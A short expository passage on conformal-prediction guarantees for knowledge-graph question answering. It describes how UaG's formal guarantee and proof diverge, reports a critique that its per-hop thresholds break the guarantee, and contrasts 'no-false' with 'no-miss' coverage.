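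An earlier system, UaG, has the same weakness. *Towards Trustworthy Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about which religions people practise in Indonesia. RoG returned only Islam. UaG returned all four gold answers, plus "The Religion of Java", which is a book, and "The Language of the Gods", a name for Sanskrit. The paper's formal definition requires every returned entity to be correct, but its proof bounds only the chance that none is correct.

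UaG sets thresholds at each hop. Lin and colleagues argue that this breaks its guarantee, because the entities kept at one hop determine which ones it can score at the next. In their tests on CWQ, UaG failed more often than allowed at every failure-rate limit of 50% or below, although Ni and colleagues had reported that it met the targets they set.

A limit on false answers in the set would do more to prevent hallucinations than a guarantee that the set contains at least one right answer. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) separates these aims as "no-false" and "no-miss" coverage and reports meeting its targets for both on reasoning tasks other than knowledge-graph question answering.
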